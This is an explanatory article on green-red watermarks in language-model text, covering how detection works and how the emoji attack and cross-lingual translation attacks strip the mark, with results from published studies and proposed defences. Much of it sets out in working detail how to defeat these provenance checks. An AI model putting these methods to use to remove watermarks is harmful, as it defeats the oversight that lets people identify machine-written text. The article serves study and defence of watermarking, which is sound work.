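# The emoji attack and cross-lingual removal of green-red watermarks in language-model text

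## How green-red watermarks mark text and detect it

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider of a language model builds into the model's choice of words. Readers do not notice the pattern, but a program with the right key can find it and so recognise the text as machine-made. Other detection methods train a classifier on the differences between human and machine prose, or search a record of everything a model has written for matches. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, note that classifiers may raise more false alarms against non-native speakers and may weaken as models improve, while a full record of conversations raises privacy concerns. A watermark avoids these problems because the provider creates the difference that the detector later measures.

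*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the green-red watermark, an early and much-studied design of this kind. Later work calls it KGW after the paper's first three authors. Two attacks defeat it by changing what the model writes. In the emoji attack, the user asks for an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. In the cross-lingual watermark removal attack, the user has the model answer in one language and then translates the answer into another. Neither attack requires the key or knowledge of which words carry the mark.

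### One step of generation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or word fragments. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 of them or more. To produce the next token, an unmarked model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. KGW intervenes between the scoring and the draw:

1. The model scores the whole vocabulary, given the text so far.
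2. The watermarking code takes the last h tokens and feeds them, together with a secret key, into a hash function: a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The result is the context hash, and h is the context width.
3. The context hash seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
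4. The code adds a constant δ to the score of every green token and leaves the red scores alone.
5. The model converts the adjusted scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

At the next step, the context has shifted by one token, so the code computes a new hash and draws new lists. A word that is green after "the" may well be red after "a".

Adding δ to a token's score multiplies its odds by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. The effect depends on how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. If γ = 0.25 and a great many tokens are equally likely, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to about 71%. But if one token has a probability of 99%, as "Obama" might after "Barack", it keeps a probability of about 93% even when it is red and every alternative is green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose this method over a simpler rule that bans red tokens outright, because the ban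 would sometimes make "Barack Obama" impossible to write.

The drawback is that predictable text carries little signal. In one of the failures shown in the paper, a sports report, the model reproduced a human-written passage almost word for word. The watermark could influence almost none of the word choices, and the text scored below the average for unmarked writing.

### Detection

The detector needs the text, the key and the same way of cutting text into tokens. It does not need the model or the prompt. At each position it reads the preceding h tokens, recomputes the context hash, rebuilds the green list and checks whether the token that actually follows is on it. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should land on green about a γ share of the time. If G is the number of green tokens among T tokens, the excess over that expectation, in standard deviations, is

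z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Detectors commonly declare a text watermarked when z exceeds 4. Under the test's assumptions, unmarked text passes that threshold about 3 times in 100,000.

An unmarked text of T = 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector finds 110, then z = (110 − 50)/6.1, or about 9.8, which is too high to plausibly attribute to chance. A count of 75 would have been enough to cross the threshold. A passage of only 34 tokens would also cross it if 55% of them were green, the same share as in the 200-token text.

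Results for real outputs of this length are similar to the example. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4% of 505 watermarked texts of about 200 tokens at the threshold of 4, with no false positives. Halving δ to 1 lowered the detection rate to 72.9%.

There is more reason to doubt the false-alarm rate than the detection rate, because the formula treats each token as an independent draw and human writing repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that names Barack Obama thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one chance result. Counting each repeated sequence only once corrects for this. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. In theory, a threshold of 3.09 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The uncorrected test needed a higher threshold to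 reach that rate even on long texts, while the corrected test's threshold settled close to 3.09. On very short texts, the right threshold was nearer 4.

Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) point out in *AutoMark* that such guarantees about false positives hold on average over all possible keys, but a provider deploys only one key. They imagine a detector that randomly divides the vocabulary into a hundred classes and flags any text whose last token falls in the first class. Averaged over keys, it wrongly flags at most 1% of human-written text. But if the provider's key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector will flag most of what people write.

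### The same tokens in the same contexts

The text does not record which green list applied at each position, so the detector reconstructs each list from the neighbouring tokens. The reconstruction is correct only if those tokens are the same as when the model generated the text. Both attacks exploit this dependency.

When h = 1, substituting one token disrupts the watermark at two positions. The new token is green or red by chance. The next token is unchanged, but its context is different, so the detector computes a different hash and rebuilds the wrong list. Against that list, the token is green with probability γ, as in unmarked text, so the detector can't measure the model's preference for green at that position.

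Ordinary editing does this only in some places, so it tends not to remove the watermark. Suppose an editor spoils half the positions in the 200-token example. The 100 intact positions still yield 55 green tokens and the 100 spoiled ones yield 25, which gives a total of 80 and a z-score of about 4.9. The editor would have to spoil roughly three positions in five to bring the z-score below 4. Longer texts need even more editing, because a small excess of green tokens is easier to detect in a larger sample. If rewriting leaves 30% of tokens green where chance would give 25%, about 1,200 tokens are enough to detect the watermark.

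Experiments on paraphrasing bear this out, at least for the paraphrasers of 2023. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and a model built for paraphrasing rewrite marked texts in full. They scored the detector by AUC, its chance of ranking a random marked text above a random unmarked one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for originals of 600. Human volunteers who were trying to remove the mark did better, but the detector could still find it after an average of 800 tokens of their rewriting, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Paraphrasers keep names, long words and stock phrases, each of which preserves a few tokens with their contexts intact. A stronger paraphraser might preserve fewer, and an attack that changed every context would preserve none.

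### Choosing the context width

The main reason to keep h small is to limit the damage from each edit. When the code hashes h tokens together, every token helps determine the next h green lists, so one substitution changes all of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this effect attack amplification. With h = 5 and half the vocabulary green, changing one token adds an average of 2.5 red tokens later in the text. They recommend an h of 2 or 3 for the plain rule.

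Secrecy, however, favours a longer context, meaning a larger h. Someone who collects enough output can tabulate which tokens follow a given context unusually often, and so work out its green list without the key. Recovering every list by brute force takes on the order of V^(1+h) tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. For V = 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and 125 trillion at h = 2. Short contexts also recur constantly, and the watermark favours the same words each time, which makes the text less varied. The Unigram watermark is the limiting case, h = 0, with one fixed green list for all contexts.

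In 2026, Gloaguen and colleagues found the same trade-off in a watermark that has no green list. Shorter contexts survived more edits but repeated more often. The detector has to discard repeats, and at context widths of 0 and 1 it discards so many that the loss of evidence can cancel the gain in robustness.

The min-hash rule makes the green list less sensitive to edits. It hashes each of the h context tokens separately and uses the lowest result as the seed. If four context tokens hash to 71, 12, 58 and 90, the seed is 12, and the other three tokens don't affect the green list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the chance that changing one context token alters the list at 1/h, or 25% here. This is too low because the replacement may itself hash lower than the other tokens; including that case raises the chance to 40%. One substitution therefore changes one or two of the next four lists on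 average, while the plain rule would change all four.

In follow-up experiments with GPT-3.5's paraphrases, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that small widths were the most robust, and that a rule which hashes the sum of the context tokens deteriorated as h grew. Min-hash stayed robust at larger widths, but the text was less varied. Their preferred secure version uses min-hash at h = 4 and also includes the candidate token in the hash that determines its colour. This version produced text as varied as the plain rule at h = 1 and was more robust to paraphrase. For most of their experiments, though, they kept the plain rule with h = 1, γ = 0.25 and δ = 2.

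### Use in late 2026

SynthID-Text, the best-documented commercial watermark, is not a green-red scheme, but it also seeds its choices from the preceding tokens. In the version that Dathathri and colleagues tested, the seed is a hash of a secret key and the last four tokens. The system samples a pool of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, a function that depends on the seed assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the candidate with the higher value wins its match, with ties broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token. To detect the watermark, a program recomputes these values from the text and checks whether their average is unusually high. When each match has two candidates, every token keeps its original probability on average over seeds, so the scheme does not consistently favour particular words as δ does.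 As in KGW, the detector needs intact contexts.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced the watermark for the Gemini app and website in May 2024, and Google staff confirmed in a 2026 developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, that text from the programming interface carries it too. Claude uses a version of the same method to comply with the EU AI Act, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Article 50 of the Act, in effect since 2 August 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026), requires providers to make the origin of AI output detectable, though systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*. Google and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code that calls for watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, PPC Land reports. Anthropic's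 support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 covered models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and warns that six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably under non-default sampling settings. Only selected organisations can use the detector so far. Anthropic also warns that the mark may be undetectable in very short passages or in text that has been heavily edited, paraphrased or translated. A positive result does not prove that Claude wrote the text, since it may only have proofread or translated a person's writing.

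## The emoji attack and the defences against it

A watermark can survive paraphrasing because paraphrasing leaves some contexts intact. The emoji attack leaves almost none intact and requires no rewriting. The user only deletes the emojis that the model has put after every word.

Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, described the trick in a social media post in January 2023. In their paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues call attacks of this type generative attacks and rate them "the strongest tools against watermarking to our knowledge". They illustrate the trick with ChatGPT output dated 15 December 2022 but give no detection scores for it, so the example shows only that the model could follow the instruction. An unrelated jailbreaking method from 2025, also called Emoji Attack, uses emojis to mislead models that judge whether text is harmful.

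### Why the signal disappears

In KGW with h = 1, if the model writes "The 🙂 cat 🙂 sat 🙂", the emoji before "cat" seeds the list that the model favours when it chooses "cat". After the user deletes the emojis, the token before "cat" is "The", so the detector rebuilds a different list, and "cat" is on it only by chance.

In the 200-token example, generating an emoji after every word and then removing the emojis would lower the expected green count from 110 to 50, the same as for unmarked writing, and the expected z-score from 9.8 to 0. The model favoured green tokens just as strongly, but the detector checks each token against the wrong list.

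The attack is much less effective when the model leaves out some of the emojis. At h = 1 an emoji spoils only the word that follows it, so adding emojis after half the words does no more damage than the editor who spoiled half the positions, and z is still about 4.9. The detector misses the text only when the model adds an emoji after at least about three words in five.

Attack amplification makes watermarks with wider contexts easier to defeat. Under the plain rule with h = 4, an emoji after every fourth word is enough to disrupt the watermark at every position.

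Real text also contains words that the model splits into several tokens. The second fragment of such a word follows the first both before and after the emojis are stripped, so its context doesn't change. This helps the detector only slightly. Even if 40 of the 200 tokens were such fragments and carried the full signal, the z-score would be about 2, and the end of a word is usually too predictable to carry much signal.

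### Why min-hash resists in part

Because the min-hash rule takes its seed from a single context token, the seed can stay the same when only part of the context does. Suppose h = 4 and the model puts the same one-token emoji after every one-token word. When the model chooses a word, the last four tokens are two words and two copies of the emoji. After the emojis are removed, the detector scores that word using the same two words and the two words before them.

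Five different tokens are involved: the emoji, the two shared words and the two older words. The model and the detector arrive at the same seed only if one of the shared words has the lowest hash of the five. The hashes behave like random numbers, so the chance is 2/5. The expected number of green tokens is then

200 × (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 74

and z is about 3.9, just short of the threshold. A text of about 210 tokens would reach it on average. If every emoji is different, six tokens compete instead of five, the chance falls to 1/3, and the text needs about 300 tokens.

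The 2/5 figure is an average over keys, but a provider uses only one key. If that key gives the emoji a very low hash, the emoji seeds every list and none of the original seeds survive. If the hash is high, about half survive and z approaches 4.9. The expected z is above 4 for roughly two keys in three. The result varies less from key to key in the secure version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues prefer, which also hashes the candidate word. The emoji's hash then changes with each candidate, so a single text comes close to the average.

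Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) write in *MarkMyWords*, a benchmark for text watermarks, that the emoji attack defeats every scheme whose randomness depends on the text. They count min-hash among these schemes but did not test the attack. On the calculation above, their claim is too strong for long texts, because 800 words with a repeated emoji would still have an expected z-score of about 7.8.

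### Other reversible rules, and what they cost

Inserting an emoji after every word is one of many rules that a model can apply and a user can undo. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also show ChatGPT replacing every "a" with "e". Restoring the letters changes the tokens themselves as well as their contexts.

In another example, the model writes a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "i", which looks the same. Lookalike letters are known to disrupt detectors; for example, swapping them into "Lighthouse" turns two tokens into nine. The usual remedy is for the detector to convert them back before analysing the text. But if the model itself wrote the Cyrillic letters, this conversion produces tokens that the model never chose, which completes the attack without the user having to replace the letters.

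Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) add two stronger versions of the emoji attack in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. In the alphabet attack, the model inserts a different vocabulary token after each word, in a known order, instead of an emoji. In the code-book attack, the model replaces every token with another according to a table, which might map each token to the next one in the vocabulary's numbering. The user then reverses the substitution.

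Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that under these rules the user pays for extra tokens, the inserted symbols take up part of the model's context, and only a strong model can follow the rule without writing worse. A one-token emoji after every one-token word doubles the length of the output. In their illustration, the letter swap noticeably reduced ChatGPT's ability. Zhao and colleagues saw no real risk in the code book because it forces the model so far from its normal writing. They were judging the models of 2023, and their conclusion becomes less reassuring as models get better at following arbitrary rules.

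### Tests on models from 2023

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models*, ran the attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model. They asked the model to put an asterisk between tokens, removed the asterisks and ran the detectors on the remaining text. Their own method, SIR, derives the green list from the meaning of the preceding text. They report detection rates and F1, a score that combines the share of marked texts found with the share of flagged texts that are in fact marked (1 is perfect).

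| Watermark | What determines the green list | F1 before attack | F1 after attack | Detected after attack, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW-1 | the key only (one fixed list) | 0.997 | 0.990 | 97.3% |
| KGW-2 | one preceding token | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.6% |
| KGW-4 | three preceding tokens | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.4% |
| SIR | meaning of the preceding text | 1.000 | 0.986 | 96.9% |

The paper attributes KGW-1's survival to its use of a single global list, which makes it equivalent to the Unigram watermark. Despite the names, the scheme with h = 1 is KGW-2, and it failed, as expected from the mechanism.

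The paper does not report how many asterisks the model inserted, but the results allow a rough estimate. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector found 34.5% of the KGW-2 texts, so a little signal remained. With the numbers from the 200-token example, this corresponds to intact contexts at about one position in ten, some of which may be word fragments. Llama-2 must therefore have followed the instruction almost everywhere.

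The estimate can't be precise, because the figures for the two failing schemes are inconsistent with each other. On equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.667, so the best achievable score should be at least that, not 0.532. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because the difference between 97% and less than 1% is so large.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Robust Watermark For Large Language Models*, repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model and an asterisk after each word. At a 1% false-alarm rate, Unigram's detector found 88.8% of the marked texts (F1 0.936) and SIR's found 75.5% (F1 0.856). Unigram's word list is fixed, so deleting the asterisks cannot change a word's colour. The texts it missed must have another cause, perhaps shorter or more predictable answers from the chat model. SIR's weaker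 result may also reflect a stricter test. In their paraphrasing experiments, Feng and colleagues withheld the prompt from the detector, which SIR's original evaluation did not do, and they attribute SIR's poor results in those experiments to this difference.

Feng and colleagues' own watermark reached an F1 of 0.929. This is surprising, because a neural network colours each candidate word after reading the two tokens before it, one of which would normally be an asterisk. They attribute the result to shuffling the order of tokens when training the detector. The network's colours may also depend mostly on the candidate word and only weakly on its context, which would make the scheme resemble a fixed list. They did not include a context-seeded KGW for comparison.

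Liu, Cong and colleagues (2024) compared eight watermarks under twelve attacks in *On Evaluating The Performance of Watermarked Machine-Generated Texts Under Adversarial Attacks*. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote book reports, stories and fake news in response to 296 instructions. In the emoji condition, two "@" signs followed each word. They found the emoji attack to be among the more effective against KGW, along with typos, random token edits and translation. They show the individual detection rates only in charts, and their summary score does not separate the emoji attack from one that trains a copy of the model.

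*RMCW* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that KGW detected 0.0% of 500-token texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under an emoji attack, at 1% false alarms, but this was probably not Goodside's attack. The paper lists it as a post-processing attack, and its threat model has the attacker edit text that the model has already written, which suggests that the emojis were inserted into finished answers. Like Goodside's attack, this separates each word from the context that determined its list, but it does not test whether a model can write well while adding emojis. KGW's AUC was 0.286, well below the 0.5 that stripped text should give, which is another reason to doubt that the result measures Goodside's attack.

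### Refusing the request

As a defence, Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose training the model to refuse such requests. Developers would add examples of them to the fine-tuning data, as they already do for other kinds of malicious prompt. Piet and colleagues suggest that advanced prompt filters might also work.

Both defences depend on recognising a bad request, and a request for emojis is not obviously bad. People ask for odd formatting as a joke, for a game or to teach children to read, and refusing would needlessly annoy them. A provider also can't list every rule to refuse, because any reversible change to the text would work for the attack. Even asking for the answer in French would work, and a provider could hardly refuse that request.

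Checking the output would be easier than interpreting the prompt. An answer with a symbol after every word is easy to spot, and a provider could block or at least record it. This would catch the emoji attack but might miss one that uses a subtler rule.

### Making the green list survive deletion

The provider can instead exclude emojis from the context hash that determines the green list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues already recommend that the code ignore extra white space when it computes this hash. If it skipped emojis too, "cat" would get the same green list with or without an emoji before it, so deleting the emojis would not disrupt the watermark. The alphabet attack gets around this defence by inserting ordinary vocabulary tokens, which the code cannot skip without also skipping real words.

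When h = 1 and the user has chosen a single emoji, the detector could also counter the attack by searching for that emoji. The emoji seeds the same green list for every word, so a detector that tried the right one would recover the whole signal. Trying 4,000 symbols would require raising the threshold from 4 to about 5.7 to keep the false-alarm rate the same, but the original text in the example has a z-score of 9.8, which is still well above the threshold. The detector would need to correct for repeated words, and a varied sequence of emojis would defeat the search.

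The Unigram watermark uses a fixed green list, so a green word stays green whatever precedes it. Zhao and colleagues prove that the scheme is about twice as robust to edits as KGW with h = 1.

Emojis can still distort Unigram's count if the user leaves them in. Suppose a text contains 200 words and 200 copies of one emoji. If the emoji is red, a marked text has 110 green tokens out of 400 and a z-score of only 1.2. If the emoji is green, even an unmarked text has 250 green tokens and a z-score of 17. Zhao and colleagues therefore offer an alternative detector, "Unique", which counts each distinct token once. On 6,200 unmarked texts, including essays by learners of English, Unique's false-alarm rate closely matched the theoretical rate. An alphabet inserted by the model and left in the text would only dilute the signal, provided whoever chose the alphabet did not know the key.

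The drawback of a fixed list is that it must stay secret, because an attacker who works out enough of it can avoid the green words. Liu, Pan and colleagues compared the frequencies of 181 common words in marked and natural text and confirmed that shorter contexts make the colours easier to guess. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off but argue that the attack is hard without access to the unmarked model, and they suggest changing the list from time to time. The detector would then have to check older lists as well. Secrecy does not help against the code book, which replaces the green words themselves. Zhao and colleagues concede that this attack breaks every watermark, including theirs.

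SIR is a compromise. Its rules are harder to infer than a fixed list but do not depend on exact tokens. SIR derives its list from a numerical representation of the text's meaning, and it works against asterisks because they hardly change that representation. Liu, Pan and colleagues note that this depends on the robustness of the model that computes the representation. A letter swap would be a harder test, since the model would have to produce similar representations for a page of misspellings and the corrected version.

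RMCW relies on position instead of context. A secret key sorts the vocabulary into bins, and an error-correcting code sets the order in which the model should favour them. The detector looks for fragments of this pattern, even when they are spread out at regular intervals. An emoji after every word spreads them out in this way, which probably explains why Wang and colleagues still detected 95.5% of their texts. Irregular insertions would disrupt the pattern more. The bins are also fixed, like Unigram's list.

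### Commercial watermarks

In a 4 August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI described a text watermark that it had developed but not released. It reported that the watermark was highly accurate and held up well against local tampering, such as paraphrasing. The watermark was less robust to changes that affect the whole text, such as translating it, rewording it with another model, or asking the model to insert a special character between words and then deleting that character. OpenAI concluded that bad actors could trivially circumvent the watermark. It was also weighing the risk that a watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.

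The statement contains no detection rates or description of how the watermark works, but the pattern is what one would expect of a watermark seeded from the preceding tokens.

The published version of SynthID-Text should have the same weakness. An emoji anywhere among the last four tokens changes the seed, and deleting the emoji leaves the detector with the wrong one. The knockout tournament does not help, because the detector needs the seed to recompute which token should have won. Wang and colleagues tested their emoji attack on a different watermark that also uses seeded sampling instead of a green list, and detection fell from 98.9% to 1.9%.

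This remains a prediction for SynthID-Text, because none of the tests described above included it. The commercial versions may compute their seeds differently from the published one, for instance by skipping emojis. The tests also do not show how often Gemini or Claude would comply with such a request over a long answer, though this matters less at a context width of four than at one.

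## The cross-lingual watermark removal attack

The emoji attack works only if the model keeps up an odd instruction through a long answer. The cross-lingual watermark removal attack (CWRA) needs nothing stranger than an answer in another language. He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, describe three steps:

1. The attacker translates the prompt into a pivot language, such as Chinese.
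2. The watermarked model answers in Chinese.
3. A translator without a watermark turns the answer into English.

The Chinese answer carries the watermark. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, generated text in eleven languages, including Chinese, with three open models. When the base models continued a given sentence, KGW's AUC was at least 0.987 in every language. With the chat versions of the same models it fell as low as 0.848, so the signal can be fairly weak before the attack begins. The third step removes the watermark because it influenced the choice of Chinese tokens, but the detector is run on English tokens, which the translator chose without a green list.

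### Why it removes more than re-translation

In re-translation, the user translates a finished English answer into Chinese and back. A sentence in the watermarked answer, such as "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday," may well come back word for word. The watermark influenced the choice of those English words, and they appear again in their original contexts, so the detector can still detect the watermark.

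In CWRA, the translator might write exactly the same sentence, but the watermark had no part in choosing the English words. According to He et al., the difference arises because paraphrasing and re-translation keep some of the original word sequences, while switching languages keeps fewer. The strings that can survive CWRA are mostly names, numbers and others that look the same in both languages. These are usually predictable, so they carry little watermark signal to begin with.

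A user can also translate a finished answer once, for example by turning an English article into Arabic. This removes the watermark in the same way as the third step of CWRA. CWRA differs only in also translating the prompt, so that the final text is in the attacker's original language. Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, point out that people who work in two languages may remove a watermark without meaning to.

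### Why a fixed green list does not help

Unigram's fixed green list withstands the emoji attack but not translation, which replaces the words. If the Chinese word for "cat" is green, "cat" is green only with probability γ, because the key assigns the two colours independently. With γ = 0.25, a Chinese answer with 55% green tokens therefore becomes an English text with about 25%, the same as unmarked writing.

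Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, make the same distinction between translation and paraphrase. A paraphrase stays in one language and uses largely the same set of tokens, while a translation uses a different set.

Al Ghanim and colleagues tested one-way translation between English and three other languages (Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian). KGW's lowest AUC was 0.55, for Arabic text translated into English, which is what CWRA would produce with Arabic as the pivot. Unigram's lowest was 0.57, in both directions between English and Arabic. Each attack test used only 100 texts, which gives these figures a margin of error of about 0.08. Both are close to chance, and the difference between them is too small to rank the two schemes. Translation also badly damaged EXP, a watermark that uses the key and preceding tokens to fix the random draw of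 the next token. Al Ghanim and colleagues suspect this is because EXP uses a longer context than KGW, four tokens instead of one.

### How much of the signal survives one translation

Before testing the full attack, He and colleagues measured cross-lingual consistency, or how well a watermark keeps its strength through translation. They took 500 English prompts from a collection of web text and had Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B write 200-token continuations. GPT-3.5 then translated these into Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

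They compared three watermarks: KGW with the min-hash rule and a context width of four, SIR, and the "unbiased watermark". The unbiased watermark seeds each choice from the previous five tokens but leaves every token's probability unchanged when averaged over seeds.

Two measures compare the strength S of the mark in the original with its strength Ŝ in the translation. The first is the Pearson correlation, which is near 1 if the texts with the strongest marks before translation also have the strongest marks afterwards. The second is the relative error, the average of |Ŝ − S| / |S|. Both are needed because if translation halved every score, the correlation would still be 1 but the relative error would be 50%. The table gives averages over the four target languages.

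| Watermark | Correlation, Baichuan | Correlation, Llama-2 | Relative error, Baichuan | Relative error, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.051 | 0.101 | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Unbiased | 0.138 | 0.190 | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| SIR | 0.284 | 0.212 | 90.4% | 83.8% |

If none of the watermark survived, the relative error would be roughly 100%. KGW's error of 90% to 93% is equivalent to a z-score falling from 9.8 to between about 0.7 and 1. Its correlations mean that the original score explains about 1% or less of the variation in the score after translation. SIR did best on both measures but still lost most of its watermark strength.

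He and colleagues found that an English watermark survived no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, even though French and German share an alphabet and many words with English. KGW did worse in the two European languages. With Baichuan, its error was 98% for French and 95% for German, against 87% for Chinese and 92% for Japanese. A shared word helps KGW only if the token that seeded the word's green list also survives nearby, and differences in grammar and word order make that unlikely.

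### The attack on summaries and answers

He and colleagues tested the full attack on two English tasks, summarising news articles from the Multi-News dataset and answering questions from ELI5 that call for long explanations. Baichuan-7B generated the text for 500 examples of each task, and the attack used Chinese as the pivot language. GPT-3.5 did all the translating and paraphrasing, so any difference between the attacks could not be due to one using a better rewriting model.

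CWRA reduced watermark detection more than paraphrasing or re-translation did. Across both tasks, the AUC fell to 0.61 for KGW, 0.54 for the unbiased watermark and 0.67 for SIR.

He and colleagues describe this as a random-guessing level. That description fits 0.54 but not 0.67, at which the detector still ranks a marked text above an unmarked one two times in three. The difference is small, though, for a provider who must avoid false accusations. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.67 catches about 4% of marked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUC of 0.61 catches about 3%. But if SIR's remaining signal builds up with length as independent evidence would, the detector would catch about 36% of marked texts ten times as long.

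The reason KGW stayed above 0.5 at all is less clear. Names and numbers that passed through unchanged may have contributed. Or GPT-3.5's English may have happened to contain slightly more green tokens under the particular key than the unmarked comparison texts did.

He and colleagues also claim that the attack does not reduce text quality. They scored quality with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference answer. The table shows ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words.

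| Task | Watermark | No attack | Paraphrase | CWRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | KGW | 14.24 | 15.10 | 18.98 |
| Summaries | Unbiased | 13.65 | 14.72 | 15.88 |
| Summaries | SIR | 13.34 | 15.56 | 17.38 |
| Answers | KGW | 19.00 | 18.45 | 18.23 |
| Answers | Unbiased | 11.70 | 14.38 | 15.20 |
| Answers | SIR | 16.95 | 17.17 | 17.47 |

CWRA raised the score in five of the six cases. He and colleagues guess that Baichuan writes better in Chinese than in English. Their re-translation results support this. GPT-3.5 also wrote the final English in re-translation, but the summary scores moved by less than 0.3 points, so its skill as a translator can't explain gains of 2 to 5 points. The remaining explanations are that Baichuan did better work in Chinese or that GPT-3.5 made the prompts clearer when it translated them.

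The gain may therefore not carry over to a model that is strongest in English. An English-speaking attacker would then get a worse answer by using another language as the pivot. English could still be a useful pivot for an attacker who wanted text in a language the model handles poorly.

ROUGE is also a weak test of quality. It does not measure factual accuracy, and an ELI5 question has many good answers that share few words with the reference. All the scores in the table are low, with or without an attack. There is no sign in them that CWRA ruined the text, but only human readers or a more careful comparison could show that it did no harm.

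### Re-translation in later tests

Later studies disagree about how much damage re-translation does. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) translated watermarked English texts into French, German or Spanish and back, using small open translation models and 100 prompts. Unigram's mean z-score fell only from 8.43 to between 6.0 and 6.5. They count an attack as successful only if the z-score drops below 0, which happened in 4% to 5% of cases. This criterion makes Unigram look safer than it was. If the scores are normally distributed with the reported means and spreads, between 25% and 30% of the re-translated texts would score below the usual detection threshold of 4, compared with about 7% before the attack.

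The published version of SynthID-Text also kept part of its signal in these tests. Its mean score fell from 0.563 to between 0.526 and 0.530, compared with 0.501 for unmarked text. About 40% to 47% of the excess over unmarked text remained, even though the scheme needs several tokens in a row to come back intact.

In *Signature vs. Substance*, Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025) found far more damage. They watermarked text from a small OPT model, then translated it into French and back with a multilingual version of Llama-3-8B. They also paraphrased the same text with Llama-3-8B. EWD, in the table below, is a variant of KGW whose detector gives more weight to positions where several words were plausible.

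| Watermark | AUC, no attack | AUC, paraphrase | AUC, re-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Unbiased | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| EWD | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| SIR | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

KGW did worse here under re-translation than under CWRA in He and colleagues' experiment, where its AUC was 0.61. The two experiments used different models and translators, so they don't show that re-translation is the stronger attack. Results probably vary between studies because some translators are more literal than others. Ng and colleagues' small models returned wording very close to the original, while a chat model may rephrase freely in both directions. Guo and colleagues don't report how closely their re-translated texts matched the originals, so some of the drop may be due to lost content.

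CWRA depends much less on this, because even the most literal translator has no watermarked English to reconstruct. Al Ghanim and colleagues' results fit this account. They also translated texts, paraphrased them and translated them back, and found that the last step restored some of the watermark signal.

### Summarising as well as translating

*CLSA* (Ganesan, 2025) adds a summarising step. The attacker translates a finished, marked text into a pivot language, shortens it to 15–25% of its length with a summarising model, and can then translate the summary back. In tests with 300 texts per language, KGW's AUC on Spanish fell from 0.976 to 0.584, and to 0.511 after translation back. SIR's AUC on Hindi fell from 0.987 to 0.568. The results differed most from CWRA's on X-SIR, He and colleagues' extension of SIR to resist translation, which scored 0.823 under CWRA with Chinese as the pivot and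 0.53 under the summarising attack.

Shortening a text weakens any watermark, but this alone can't explain the results. Cutting the 200-token example to 40 tokens without changing its share of green tokens would lower the z-score from 9.8 to about 4.4, and the AUC would still be above 0.99. Most of the loss in detectability must come from the new wording. Ganesan argues that translation and compression work best together, but did not test a summary in the original language, which would have separated their effects.

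Some of the figures also suggest that the detectors were responding to something other than the watermark. Unigram's AUC on Hindi was 0.417, further below 0.5 than chance would normally produce with 300 texts. A drawback of the attack is that it leaves the attacker with a summary instead of the full text. Ganesan checked length and readability but reports no automatic quality scores.

### Whether the attacker still needs the watermarked model

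Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that paraphrasing is a limited threat. An attacker whose own model is as good as the watermarked one could just use it to write the text. Paraphrasing with a weaker model can remove some of the watermark, but it makes the text worse.

The argument applies fully to He and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-3.5 was a much stronger model than Baichuan-7B. In the summarising task, GPT-3.5 had to translate the news articles into Chinese before Baichuan could summarise them, so anyone with access to GPT-3.5 would have saved time by asking it for the summary. The experiment shows that translation removes the watermark, but not that an attacker with only a weak translator would get a good text.

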